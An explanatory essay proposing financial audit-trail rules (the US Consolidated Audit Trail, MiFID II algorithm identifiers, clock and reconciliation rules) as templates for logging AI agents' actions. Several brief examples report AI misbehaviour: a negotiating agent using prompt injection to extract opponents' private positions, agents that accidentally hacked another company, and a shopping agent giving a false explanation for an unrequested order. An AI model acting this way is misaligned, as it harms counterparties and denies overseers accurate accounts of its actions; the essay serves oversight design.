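# Financial record-keeping mandates as templates for AI agent action logs

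## What do financial record rules do, and what is an AI agent's log?

Financial record-keeping mandates are laws and rules that require brokers, banks and exchanges to record what they do in the markets, keep the records for a set time, and give them to the authorities. The records cover orders to buy and sell, the resulting trades, and much of what staff write to customers and to each other. They are meant to let someone who was not there work out what happened and who did it, perhaps a year later. Researchers and some governments now want similar records for AI agents, which are software systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. The financial rules offer several decades of experience, good and bad, with this kind of record-keeping.

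An *order* is an instruction to buy or sell a security, such as 500 shares of a company, sometimes only at a stated price. The customer's order goes to a *broker*, a firm that trades for customers, and the broker chooses where to send it. *Trade Execution* (2013), an investor guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), lists the options: an *exchange* (an organised market that brings buyers and sellers together), a dealer willing to take the other side of the trade, an electronic network that matches orders automatically, or another division of the broker's own firm. Some of these destinations pay the broker for the business. One order can therefore leave records at several companies, and possibly none of them sees its whole path.

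The SEC is the *regulator*, the public authority that supervises brokers and exchanges. US law also makes each exchange a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), which must police its own members. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an association to which brokers belong, is an SRO too. The SEC and the SROs all rely on audit trails, which are time-ordered records that let someone reconstruct a sequence of events. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that they do so because the vast majority of trading is now electronic, very fast and spread over many venues.

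### Keeping, reporting and supervising

Financial record-keeping rules impose three separate duties, and a firm can meet one while breaking another.

*Keeping* means that the firm makes a record and stores it. In the United States, SEC Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 set out which records a broker must make, how long it must hold them and in what format. FINRA's *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) explains that a broker that stores records electronically must either use storage that nobody can overwrite or erase, or run a system that meets a separate audit-trail requirement. The rules also cover business emails, texts and chat messages. The records stay at the firm until somebody asks for them.

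*Reporting* means that the firm sends data to an authority. For decades, American regulators requested trading data by sending brokers questionnaires known as "blue sheets". In the late 1980s they moved to an electronic version, which is still in use and covers only completed trades. Firms now also report routinely, without waiting for a request, to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database that links order events across US brokers and exchanges. These reports cover every stage of an order's life, including changes and cancellations. The EU's 2014 directive on markets in financial instruments, MiFID II, and its companion regulation also contain both kinds of duty.

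*Supervising* means somebody at the firm reads the records and acts on what they find. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires each member to run a supervisory system that suits its business. In practice that includes sampling staff messages, following up on alerts about suspicious trading, and checking that the data sent to the CAT match the firm's own books.

The faults that FINRA found at its members show that a firm can meet one of these duties without meeting the others. Some firms had sent trade data to the CAT without keeping the underlying books to support it. Others reviewed staff messages but drew inadequate samples, or skipped messages in foreign languages in which they did business. A proposal to "log agents" could likewise mean keeping records, reporting them or reviewing them. Requiring a company to keep its agents' logs on its own servers for a few years is a fairly modest demand compared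 with requiring it to stream them to a government database. Neither requirement would ensure that anyone reads the logs.

### What people use a record for

Records have four main uses: detection, reconstruction, attribution and deterrence. *Audit Trails* (1997), a computer security bulletin from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives everyday examples of each.

Audit trails help with detection when people misuse access they need for their jobs. Passwords don't stop staff in a personnel office from misusing personnel files, but an audit trail can reveal that one employee prints far more files than anyone else and may be selling them. For reconstruction after a failure, an analyst retraces the recorded steps and can often tell whether the machine correctly followed an operator's mistaken instruction or the software was faulty. Attribution links an action to a person,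 which is why NIST wants each entry to contain the time, the user's identity, the command and the result. NIST also recommends recording the details of a command, because an entry showing that a user tried to delete the log file is much more useful than one showing only that the user ran "delete".

These uses have different requirements. Detection depends on timely review, and the bulletin warns that even the best-planned audit trail has limited value without it. Reconstruction can be done later, but a gap in the sequence may ruin it. Attribution fails if two people share a login, even if the record is otherwise complete.

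Deterrence is the hardest use to transfer to software. The bulletin argues that people are less likely to try to get round the rules if they know the system records their actions. This is plausible, though the bulletin gives no figures, and it depends on people having something to lose. An AI agent has no licence or salary to lose, so if a log of its actions deters anyone, it will be the people who build the agent, set its limits and decide to deploy it.

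### Two thousand laptops

An *AI agent* is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a task over several steps, with limited human direction. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), an early case for logging agents, contrasts them with an image classifier, which produces an output and takes no further action.

Most current agents are built around a language model. The model only produces text, so a surrounding program gives it a task and carries out its requests. In each cycle, the model writes some text about how to proceed and then a request in a fixed format. The program carries out the request and passes the result back to the model, and the cycle repeats. Each request to outside software, whether to send an email, look up a price or place an order, is a *tool call*. The cycle can leave two kinds of record. The *action log* holds the tool calls, with their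 inputs, results and times. The *reasoning trace* is the text the model writes as it works towards an answer or action.

Suppose a manager tells the company's AI purchasing agent to buy 200 laptops for at most $200,000. The agent chooses a supplier and delegates part of the job to the supplier's AI agent. The order that goes through is for 2,000 laptops. At $1,000 each, the most the budget allows per laptop, the bill comes to $2 million, and the company learns of it when the invoice arrives.

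Only the numbers are wholly invented. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI to negotiate binding terms with their suppliers, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026).

An investigator would want to know the exact words of the manager's instruction, whether the number and the spending limit both reached the supplier's agent, and which of the two agents first produced the figure 2,000. The investigator would also ask whether the purchasing agent saw the total before the order went through, whether any software compared it with the limit, and whether any person approved it. Because the supplier's agent works for the other side, the investigator would also have to consider foul play. PYMNTS describes a research competition, run by a team at MIT Sloan and Johns Hopkins, with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. One of the high performers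 used prompt injection, planting instructions in its messages that tricked its opponents into revealing their private negotiating positions.

No single log entry would settle all this. Looking up a supplier or sending a message is innocent, and an order form for 2,000 laptops looks much like one for 200. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposal for logs that expose later tampering, points out that the unit of harm is a sequence of actions, including what the agent retrieved, which policy the software checked and which human it consulted.

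Delegation makes the sequence harder to follow because it now crosses from one company's systems to another's. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, gives a smaller example in which agent A asks agent B to delete a file, B does so, and it is unclear who is accountable. It recommends logging every such hand-over, including who asked and under what authority.

That remedy is necessary, but it may not be enough. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines accountability as the ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility, and argues that no agent system can have it unless someone can reconstruct the system's behaviour from trustworthy evidence. Such evidence does not guarantee accountability, however. Even if a perfect log proved that the supplier's agent added the extra zero, the two companies might still argue over who pays for 1,800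 laptops, which is a question of law and contract.

### Why compare agents with traders?

Finance is a natural source for a template, partly because it has already had to deal with automated actors that move faster than people can watch. Chan and colleagues worry that an agent may take several consequential actions before any human notices, and that groups of agents may trigger reactions in each other. Their precedent is the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to each other's behaviour and US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes.

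A share order passes from customer to broker to venue, much as the laptop order passes from one company's agent to another's. Before the CAT, American regulators had to reconstruct that path from separate sources, which the SEC describes as cumbersome, slow and prone to error. Anyone investigating the laptop order from two companies' unrelated logs would probably have the same problems.

In both fields, harm often comes to light late. A manipulated price looks like any other price until someone studies the orders behind it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two months later, OpenAI was still trying to establish the full scope of what its agents had done, according to Reuters' *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (2026), which cites two people briefed on the matter. If a leading AI developer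 needs months to trace its own agents, an ordinary company with a purchasing agent is unlikely to do better without good records.

### Acts and reasons

Financial rules, however, mostly require records of acts, while proposals for AI agents also call for records of the reasons behind them. Much of the comparison depends on this large difference.

Firms report to the CAT what happened to an order, including whether a broker received, forwarded, changed, cancelled or filled it. They don't have to report why, so investigators infer motive where it matters. In spoofing, for example, a trader places orders with no intention of filling them, to mislead others about demand, and then cancels them. A pattern of large orders and quick cancellations can reveal that intention, and the SEC notes that investigators use CAT data for this purpose.

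Some financial records do contain reasons. Staff messages contain plenty, though only those that somebody happened to write down. FINRA lists it as good practice for firms to check the written rationale when a salesperson recommends swapping one annuity (a type of retirement contract) for another, and to make sure it is specific to the customer. Credit rules go further, because a US rule called Regulation B requires a lender to be able to give the principal reasons for turning an applicant down. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), a study of agents in regulated finance, concludes that the audit trail of any agent involved in a credit decision must allow the lender to recover those reasons. This is difficult when one agent fetches documents, another summarises them and a third combines the results, so the study treats the messages between agents, more than the individual calls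 to a model, as the main evidence.

Proposals for agent logs commonly ask for a record of the agent's reasoning, which financial rules require only in exceptional cases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to log inputs, tool calls, outcomes and reasoning traces, including plans that the agent considered and rejected. It drew on frontier AI developers, government institutes and academics, so this is not a fringe demand. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a paper on software design, also recommends recording why the agent decided to act. However, actions are much easier to record than reasons. In the paper's code sample, the entry written before each action contains the time, a session identifier, and the action's name and phase, but no reason for the action.

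Reasons are also harder to check. In the laptop case, an investigator can compare the order with the supplier's own copy. A reasoning trace has no independent record to compare it with. The model whose conduct is in question produced the trace, and the trace's value depends on its *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects what produced the model's output.

*AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes how an investor named Matt Smith received 72 eggs he had not asked for in November 2026. Nobody disputed that his shopping agent had put four cartons of 18 in the basket and that Smith had checked out. When he asked why, the agent replied that it could find no note explaining the choice of four. It then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs on his shopping list, but the list had no such line. The agent gave that explanation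 after the event. A reasoning trace from the moment of choice might have shown where the four cartons came from, but it might also have contained an equally plausible and equally wrong explanation.

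## How does the US Consolidated Audit Trail work?

The CAT collects reports from every exchange and broker that handles an order in a US-listed share or option, and joins them into one history of that order. Somebody investigating the 2,000 laptops would want a similar history. The CAT took 14 years to go from first proposal to full operation, and it has cost several times what the SEC expected. In November 2026 the SEC proposed to scrap the rule that created it while keeping nearly all of the reporting.

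### From blue sheets to a single trail

Brokers supplied blue sheets only on request, and the sheets covered only completed trades. A regulator therefore had to know which brokers to ask and could not see a spoofer's cancelled orders in the data.

Records of orders came later, as a result of legal settlements. In 1996 the SEC settled a case against the National Association of Securities Dealers, which later became FINRA. According to the SEC's 2026 concept release, the settlement required the association to build a time-sequenced record of orders and trades in shares listed on Nasdaq, one of the big exchanges. A settlement in 2000 required a group of options exchanges to build a similar record for options. (An *option* is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell something, often a share, at a set price.) Both trails grew, and the first eventually covered all exchange-listed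 shares.

The trails were still separate. The SEC says two sets of records can be joined reliably only if they share sufficiently precise "key fields," such as the same code for the same order. Otherwise, investigators have to match records by hand.

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 made the problem hard to ignore. Staff at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published their full account of it at the end of September, nearly five months later. The SEC had already proposed a consolidated trail on 26 May, twenty days after the crash, according to the timeline in its *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)*. The crash was a strong argument for the proposal, but twenty days is too short for it to have been the only cause.

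The SEC's 2010 proposal, *Consolidated Audit Trail*, would have required the SROs (the exchanges and FINRA) to jointly design, build and run the consolidated audit trail (CAT). The SEC adopted the proposal as Rule 613 in July 2012, approved the SROs' detailed plan in November 2016, and let brokers start reporting in five phases from 2020. FINRA switched off its old order trail in September 2021, once it was satisfied with the new data. In July 2024, the SROs told the SEC that the CAT was fully in place.

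### What firms report

Exchanges, FINRA and brokers report to the CAT, but investors do not. The SROs run the system through a company they jointly own, Consolidated Audit Trail, LLC (CAT LLC), which pays a FINRA subsidiary to process the data.

Each report describes one event in the life of an order. When an order passes from one firm to another, each firm reports it. Firms also report how they divide the shares among customers' accounts after a trade. A typical report identifies the security, the number of shares, any price limit, the time, and the firm's codes for the order.

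Brokers record these events as they happen, but they have until 8 a.m. Eastern time on the next trading day to report them. Regulators can therefore review a day's trading on the next trading day at the earliest, which is too late to stop a bad order.

### Why the clocks matter, and why they are not enough

A time-ordered record depends on accurate clocks. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) summarises the clock rules in the SEC's November 2026 proposal. Firms would have to keep most of their business clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal standard time. The limit would be one second for clocks used only for manual orders and for allocation reports. Firms would have to check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and keep the logs of those checks for at least three years. FINRA's rules already set the same two limits for brokers.

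A 50-millisecond clock tolerance is large in electronic trading. Suppose broker A sends an order at exactly 10:00:00.000 and broker B receives it one millisecond later. If A's clock runs 40 milliseconds fast and B's runs 40 milliseconds slow, both comply with the rule. But A will record sending the order at 10:00:00.040 and B will record receiving it at 9:59:59.961, so the records will show the order arriving 79 milliseconds before it was sent.

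Sorting these records by time alone would put them in the wrong order. More closely synchronized clocks would reduce the problem, at some expense, but two orders for the same stock at almost the same moment could still look alike. The CAT therefore uses codes, rather than times, to establish which records belong together.

### One order for 1,000 shares

Take a customer who asks broker A to buy 1,000 shares. Broker A passes the order to broker B, which sends 600 shares to exchange X and 400 to exchange Y. Exchange X fills its 600. The customer then changes their mind, and the firms cancel the remaining 400. In a simplified form, with invented codes, the CAT receives these reports:

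| Who reports | Event | Firm's own code | Code for the hand-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker A | Receives order for 1,000 from customer | A-17 | |
| Broker A | Sends 1,000 to broker B | A-17 | R-1 |
| Broker B | Accepts 1,000 from broker A | B-52 | R-1 |
| Broker B | Sends 600 to exchange X | B-52 | R-2 |
| Broker B | Sends 400 to exchange Y | B-52 | R-3 |
| Exchange X | Accepts 600 | X-9 | R-2 |
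| Exchange Y | Accepts 400 | Y-4 | R-3 |
| Exchange X | Trades 600 | X-9 | |
| Exchange Y | Cancels 400 | Y-4 | |
| Broker B | Cancels 400 | B-52 | |
| Broker A | Cancels 400 | A-17 | |

Four firms have now filed eleven reports about one fairly routine order, and nobody has yet put the 600 shares into the customer's account. The seller's order has its own chain of reports.

The central system then has to join the reports, which is called *linkage*. Each firm's own code links the events inside that firm, so both A-17 reports of the outgoing order belong with A's later cancellation. The hand-over codes link one firm's events to the next firm's. R-1 appears in a report from A and a report from B, so the system can connect everything under A-17 with everything under B-52. R-2 and R-3 do the same for the two exchanges. The plan describes this as a "daisy chain", according to the SEC's *Joint Industry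 Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026). When the chain is complete, the system gives all eleven reports the same code, the CAT-Order-ID. A regulator who starts from the cancelled 400 shares at exchange Y can then pull up the whole order, back to the customer.

No firm has to see the whole path for this to work. Each firm only has to agree on one code with the firm next to it. Broker A never learns the code X-9, and exchange X doesn't know that broker A exists. This is probably the most useful idea in the CAT for designing AI agent logs, because the purchasing agent and the supplier's agent in the laptop case could each keep records in their own way, as long as both recorded the same code when one handed work to the other.

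The hand-over codes also expose mistakes. Suppose broker B records R-7 instead of R-1. The CAT then has a record of an order for 1,000 shares that A sent and nobody accepted, and a record of another that B accepted and nobody sent. Comparing two independently made records of the same event is called *reconciliation*, and it doesn't require trusting either broker.

Matching reports between firms doesn't work for events that only one firm sees. If broker A took a customer's order, held it without acting on it and reported nothing, no other firm's report would show that anything was missing. An examiner might find the order in A's own books, or the customer might complain. Much of what an AI agent does happens inside a single company, where no other party would file a matching report.

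### Who the customer was

The chain leads back to a customer, who is identified by code rather than by name. Broker A's first report contains a code that A assigned to the customer's account. That code is of little use by itself, because someone could hide a scheme by spreading it over accounts at three brokers, each with an unrelated code. The CAT therefore also assigns each customer a CAT customer identifier, which is meant to be the same wherever that person trades. Brokers scramble the customer's taxpayer number before sending it, and the system derives the identifier from the scrambled version.

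The 2016 plan called for the CAT to also hold names, addresses and dates of birth, but the SEC has since removed them over privacy and security concerns. Regulators therefore need other sources to match an identifier to a name, such as the electronic blue sheets, a system from the 1980s that the CAT might have replaced. The SEC gives this as one reason regulators still rely on the blue sheets.

CAT LLC asked for comment on dropping even the identifier, along with the database behind it, which would save money. Without them, a regulator could still follow an order from one firm to another but could not easily see that the same person had placed orders at several firms.

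### Errors, corrections and penalties

Suppose our 1,000-share order took place on a Monday, in a week without holidays. Brokers must report by 8 a.m. on Tuesday. The plan gave the central system until noon on Tuesday to check the data, make a first attempt to link it and tell firms about their errors. Firms have until 8 a.m. on Thursday to send corrections. At 8 a.m. the following Monday, regulators get the corrected data with the final CAT-Order-IDs.

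This timetable has loosened, mostly to save money. In November 2023 the SEC let the processor deliver the first links by 9 p.m. on Tuesday, if it met certain conditions. The SEC has since approved a change that requires these provisional links only when it asks for them. Otherwise, the linked history of Monday's order arrives a week later. That delay hardly matters for a year-long investigation, but it would matter a lot during something like the flash crash, which is presumably when the SEC would ask for the provisional links.

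The system leaves some events unlinked. Options market makers, firms that continuously offer to buy and sell options, revise their quotes so often that linking them was expensive. In December 2024 the SEC dropped the requirement to link these quotes, though the system still collects them and checks them for basic errors.

Firms must correct their reporting errors, but they may still be penalized for them. FINRA's rules require brokers to report to the CAT on time, accurately and completely. A broker breaks these rules if its share of faulty reports exceeds a maximum error rate. FINRA can censure or fine the broker, which remains responsible even if it hires another company to do the reporting.

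An error rate is a sensible test when firms send millions of reports, because nobody gets all of them right. But it measures average quality, so a broker with a low error rate could still have misreported the few orders an investigator later needs. Even a small percentage is also a large number of events at the CAT's scale, where 1% of an average day's events in 2024 would be about six billion.

### Size and cost

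Under the 2016 plan, the CAT was expected to take in more than 58 billion records a day. In 2024 it took in 154 trillion events, an average of about 611 billion a day over 252 trading days, which is more than ten times the expected number. If all of them had occurred during the six and a half hours when the main exchanges are open, that would be about 26 million a second.

Costs grew too, though by less. The SEC estimated in 2016 that the central database would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The SROs' first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million, about four and a half times as much. In September 2025, SEC chairman Paul Atkins said the costs had "ballooned beyond belief" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*).

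The main cause was more trading, which means more messages to receive, process and store. The fees CAT LLC paid to rent computing and storage, listed in the SEC's March 2026 order, suggest that the system was getting more efficient. The last column below shows the fees divided by the number of events.

| Year | Events | Cloud fees | Fees per million events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 109 trillion | $136 million | $1.25 |
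| 2023 | 116 trillion | $128 million | $1.10 |
| 2024 | 154 trillion | $135 million | $0.88 |

Each event is extremely cheap, but there are a great many of them, and the forecast of their volume was wrong. Anyone estimating the cost of a logging mandate for AI agents should probably worry less about the cost of storing one tool call than about how many tool calls there will be in ten years.

The SROs have since cut the 2025 budget, with the SEC's permission where they needed it, to about $228 million in May 2025 and about $188 million in November. Some of the savings came from measures that the SEC had approved in December 2024, such as moving working files to cheaper storage after 15 days and deleting old test data. CAT LLC first expected these measures to save about $20 million in the first year, and later raised its estimate to about $30 million. Of the $188 million, $122 million was for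 cloud hosting and $54 million was for the FINRA subsidiary that serves as the processor. The processor's share alone was nearly as large as the SEC's 2016 estimate for the entire system. The $188 million did not include savings from further relief that the SEC granted in September 2025, which CAT LLC expected in 2026 or later.

None of these sums includes what brokers spend on their own reporting systems and on staff who follow up on errors. Cutting the central system's costs can also raise brokers' costs. CAT LLC first developed a package of cuts that would have saved the central system $70 million to $90 million a year, but never filed it because brokers' representatives objected that parts of it would raise brokers' compliance costs. The package it did file would save an estimated $55 million to $73 million.

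The SEC approved that package, with modifications, in March 2026. It makes provisional links available only on request, eases the duty to reprocess records that arrive late, and provides for the deletion of data older than three years. Deleting the data saves money, but the SEC generally has five years to seek civil penalties for a violation, so the linked history of a trade may disappear while there is still time to bring a case. Some of the firms' own records may survive longer, but in separate pieces, which is the problem the CAT was supposed to solve.

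### The fight over who pays and who decides

Much of the trouble comes from how Rule 613 divided the work. The SEC decides what the CAT must do. The SROs own and run it, but need the SEC's approval for any substantial change to the plan. Brokers advise through a committee. Under a funding model that the SEC approved in September 2023, the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the relevant SRO each owe a third of the fee on a trade. This arrangement is unlikely to keep costs down, because the SEC sets requirements that it doesn't pay for and that the brokers and SROs can't change on their own.

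Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and a trade group challenged the funding model in court. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck it down but paused its ruling so that the SEC could do an economic analysis, as Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025) reports. The SEC responded on 30 September by excusing the SROs, to reduce costs, from certain requirements on linking orders quickly, reprocessing late records, providing an online search tool and storing data. Several of the March 2026 changes made this temporary relief permanent.

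Brokers have continued to pay for the audit trail in the meantime. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing* (2026) describes a new fee, payable to CAT LLC, to cover budgeted costs from May to December 2026. The fee took effect as soon as FINRA filed it.

In April 2026 the SEC began a broader review with a concept release that sought views on nearly every aspect of the CAT, including its purpose, who should govern and fund it, how fast it should link orders, how long it should keep data, and whether it should finally replace the blue sheets. In their replies, industry groups objected mainly to the CAT's cost and governance. FINRA (2026) defended the need for a consolidated trail and urged the SEC to learn from the previous 16 years. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), a trade body for brokers and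 banks, wanted the SEC to cover the whole cost through its annual budget request to Congress. SIFMA (2026) called for an immediate end to the existing funding model. Citadel and several exchange groups also supported congressional funding.

In August, SEC chairman Atkins wrote to the head of the SROs' operating committee. He thanked the SROs for their part in the savings so far, but the title of the published letter, *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT* (Atkins, 2026), shows that he did not think the savings were sufficient.

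The proposal followed on 20 November 2026. It would replace Rule 613 with a new Rule 17a-26, under which SROs and brokers would report substantially the same information directly to the SEC or to someone it appoints. The 29 exchanges and associations that now share responsibility for the CAT would no longer be responsible for it, and Congress would fund the system. Much of the current system could therefore remain. Perhaps the same people would also run it, since SIFMA has suggested that FINRA's subsidiary could operate it for the SEC.

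Randall writes that the overhaul would cut annual operating costs by more than $100 million. That seems like a lot for a change of ownership, given that the last 2025 budget was about $188 million and that moving the bill from brokers to taxpayers does not in itself save money. The figure would make more sense if it included the roughly $60 million that the SROs cut from the 2025 budget during that year.

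This arrangement could plausibly save money, because one agency would both set the requirements and have to justify their cost to Congress. It would also expose the CAT to the yearly budget process. Congress can cut an agency's funding for almost any reason, including dislike of a recent SEC investigation, while exchanges can't refuse to pay their fees on those grounds. SIFMA backed the proposal when it came out, according to Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). So did the American Securities Association, which has led the industry's opposition to the CAT's collection of investors' data.

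The open practical questions Legis1 lists include whether exchanges would keep enough access to the data to police their own markets and whether the SEC should take over in stages. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, and the SEC has given no date for a final rule. Until it adopts one, Rule 613 remains in force and brokers must still report by 8 a.m.

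## What does MiFID II make firms record?

In the EU, MiFID II and its companion regulation, MiFIR, spread the evidence over several sets of records rather than collecting it in a single database like the CAT. Most of these records stay at the firm or the exchange until someone asks for them, but one set goes to a national regulator every working day. The most interesting part for designers of AI agent logs is two fields in that daily report, where a firm must identify the person or algorithm behind each trade.

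Much of the detail is in regulatory technical standards (RTSs), numbered rules that fill in the two main laws. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national regulators, drafts them, and the European Commission adopts them.

| Record | Who makes it | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Services, activities and transactions (MiFID II, Article 16(6)) | Investment firm | Regulator, on request |
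| Calls and messages (MiFID II, Article 16(7)) | Investment firm | Regulator or client, on request |
| Tests and changes of trading algorithms (MiFID II, Article 17; RTS 6) | Firm that trades with them | Regulator, on request |
| Orders, including cancelled ones (MiFIR, Article 25; RTS 6 and 24) | Investment firms and trading venues | Regulator, on request |
| Completed trades (MiFIR, Article 26; RTS 22) | Investment firm | Regulator, by the end of the next working day |

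### Calls, messages and orders

Article 16(6) of MiFID II, set out in ESMA's *Article 16 Organisational requirements*, imposes the broadest and vaguest record-keeping duty. A firm must keep records of everything it does for clients and in the market, in enough detail for the regulator to check that it has met its obligations. The article doesn't list which fields to record, so the firm has to judge what an investigator would need, and may learn years later that it judged wrongly.

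Article 16(7) more specifically requires firms to record phone calls and electronic messages about client orders and about trades on their own account. This includes conversations that were meant to lead to a trade but didn't. The duty covers equipment that firms provide or permit, and they must take all reasonable steps to stop staff from doing such business on private devices that the firm can't record. Firms must also warn clients about the recording and give them copies if they ask. They keep these records for five years, or for up to seven if the regulator asks, as it might during a complicated investigation, according to ESMA's *Recording of telephone conversations and electronic communications* (2016).

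Every investment firm must keep records of all its orders and transactions. High-frequency traders, whose computers send very large numbers of orders at high speed, must also store accurate, time-sequenced records of every order, cancellation and quote, as ESMA's *Record-keeping obligations of HFT firms* (2017) explains. RTS 6, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), sets the form for those records. RTS 24 covers the order records that exchanges and other trading venues keep.

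EU law doesn't require firms to send in any of these order records daily. The routine reports cover only completed trades, like the American blue sheets. To investigate spoofing, a regulator has to ask the venue for its order records. This is much cheaper than collecting 611 billion events a day, but the regulator sees the orders only if someone already suspects a problem.

### Clocks to suit the trading

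European clock rules vary with the type of trading. ESMA proposed a tolerance of 100 microseconds for the original standard, RTS 25, according to WatersTechnology's *ESMA’s ‘Final Countdown’ to MiFID 2 Targets Time Synch, Data Disaggregation*. American brokers are allowed 50 milliseconds, which is 500 times as much. The final version of RTS 25 kept the 100-microsecond limit for high-frequency trading, but allowed one millisecond for most other trading and one second for trades that people negotiate by voice.

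A new regulation replaced RTS 25 on 2 March 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Technical standards on consolidated tape under MiFIR published in OJ*. The European Commission gives the reasoning in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... supplementing Regulation (EU) No 600/2014* (2025). On venues where people agree trades by voice, several events rarely occur in the same second, and there is a delay between the agreement and its entry in the system, so a finer timestamp would cost money without making the record more accurate.

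The regulation also requires trading venues and their members to document the exact point in their systems at which they apply a timestamp. An agent's log would need the same documentation. Seconds could pass between the purchasing agent writing its request for 2,000 laptops, its software sending the request and the supplier's server receiving it, so an entry marked only "10:15:02" could refer to any of these events.

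### Tests, change logs and an off switch

Article 17 of MiFID II and RTS 6 apply to *algorithmic trading*, in which a computer automatically sets some feature of an order, such as its price, timing or size. A firm must test its algorithms before using them and again after any material change. It must also show that its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months.

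For each material change to the software, the firm records what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. This log may be the most useful record for assigning responsibility because it links a piece of software to named people, though it is easy to overlook beside the much larger files of orders and trades.

RTS 6 also requires firms to monitor their algorithmic trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. Firms must have a *kill function*, which can immediately cancel any or all of their unfilled orders at every venue. To cancel only one algorithm's orders, a firm has to know which orders that algorithm sent. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order, and this information also helps investigators later.

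### Naming the algorithm

When a trade goes through, the firm fills in a transaction report. RTS 22 (European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590*, 2017) defines the report's 65 fields. Field 57 identifies the person or algorithm inside the firm that made the investment decision, meaning the choice to buy or sell the security. Field 59 identifies the person or algorithm that decided how to carry out the trade, such as which exchange to use.

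Suppose an invented firm, Northfield, manages the savings of a client called Ms Duval and may trade for her without asking each time. One of its programs decides to buy 500 shares. A second program chooses the exchange. Some of the fields in the report would look like this, with invented codes:

| Field | What it asks for | Northfield's entry |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Firm that executed the trade | Northfield's legal entity identifier |
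| 7 | Buyer | Ms Duval's code, made from her nationality and national identifier |
| 12 | Who decided on the buyer's behalf | Northfield's legal entity identifier |
| 16 | Seller | Identifier of the clearing house that stands between buyer and seller |
| 28 | Date and time | 2026-11-30, 10:15:02.123456 |
| 30 | Quantity | 500 |
| 33 | Price | €40.00 |
| 36 | Venue | The exchange's code |
| 57 | Who or what made the investment decision | PICKER-07 |
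| 59 | Who or what determined the execution | ROUTER-12 |

A *legal entity identifier* is a 20-character code from an international register of companies, but Northfield made up PICKER-07 itself. The Commission's rules only require that the code be unique to that set of software or trading strategy, whatever it trades, and that the firm use it consistently and never give it to another algorithm.

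Suppose the regulator notices that a share's price keeps jumping just before Northfield sells. It can check Northfield's reports for that share and see that PICKER-07 was behind every trade. Venues' order records under RTS 24 carry the same codes, so the regulator can also look for orders that PICKER-07 placed and cancelled. The code doesn't show what the program does, so the regulator asks the firm in field 4 for the tests, the change log and the name of whoever approved the latest version.

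The recitals of RTS 22 describe an algorithm as something that may be "responsible for market abuse". The wording is odd, since an algorithm like PICKER-07 can't be fined. In practice, the algorithm's code identifies it, much like a part number on a machine, and Northfield keeps the duty to comply. A company could give its purchasing agent a similar code, which would let an investigator find all the orders the agent had placed without treating the agent as liable for them.

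Each firm invents its own codes for algorithms, so two firms that use the same supplier's algorithm will report it under different names, and a regulator can't tell from the reports that the same software made both sets of trades. This gap would be bigger for AI agents, because many companies' agents run on a handful of language models. A log rule for agents would probably need a shared name for the model as well as the company's own name for the agent.

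The rules are also unclear about updates. A firm has to use the same code consistently for an algorithm "or version of the algorithm", which seems to let it keep PICKER-07 after a rewrite. Someone comparing two reports made a year apart would then need the change log to find out whether the algorithm's behaviour had changed.

Field 59 allows only one answer. If a person and an algorithm both shaped the execution, the firm decides which was primarily responsible, using criteria it set beforehand, which makes it harder to blame the software after something goes wrong. But the report still names only one party to a joint decision, and decisions are normally joint when a person supervises an agent.

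Field 57 covers only decisions made inside the investment firm. If Ms Duval picked the share herself, Northfield would leave the field empty. It would do the same if she had her own AI agent pick the share and send the order, and the report would show the decision as hers. A separate field covers anyone who decides on a client's behalf, but it takes a company's identifier or a person's, and her agent has neither. The algorithm fields date from a time when trading software mostly belonged to trading firms.

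### Checking the reports

RTS 22 also requires investment firms to check their own reporting. A firm must regularly compare its trading desk's records with samples of the reports the regulator received, or with its own copies if the regulator doesn't supply samples. It must look for trades it failed to report or reported twice, and promptly tell the regulator about any error it finds.

This kind of reconciliation catches data that went missing or changed between the trading desk and the regulator, but not mistakes in the trading desk's own records. Trades on a venue can also be checked another way, because the venue gives the buyer's side and the seller's side the same transaction code, which both must report. The code serves a similar purpose to the hand-over codes in the CAT, but only for orders that have become trades.

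### What counts as an algorithm?

If a firm doesn't think a system counts as an algorithm, it won't test the system, log changes to it or give it a code. National regulators had interpreted the rules in different ways, so ESMA (2026) sent them a supervisory briefing in February 2026. The briefing isn't binding, but firms would be unwise to ignore it because the regulators who inspect them will be reading it.

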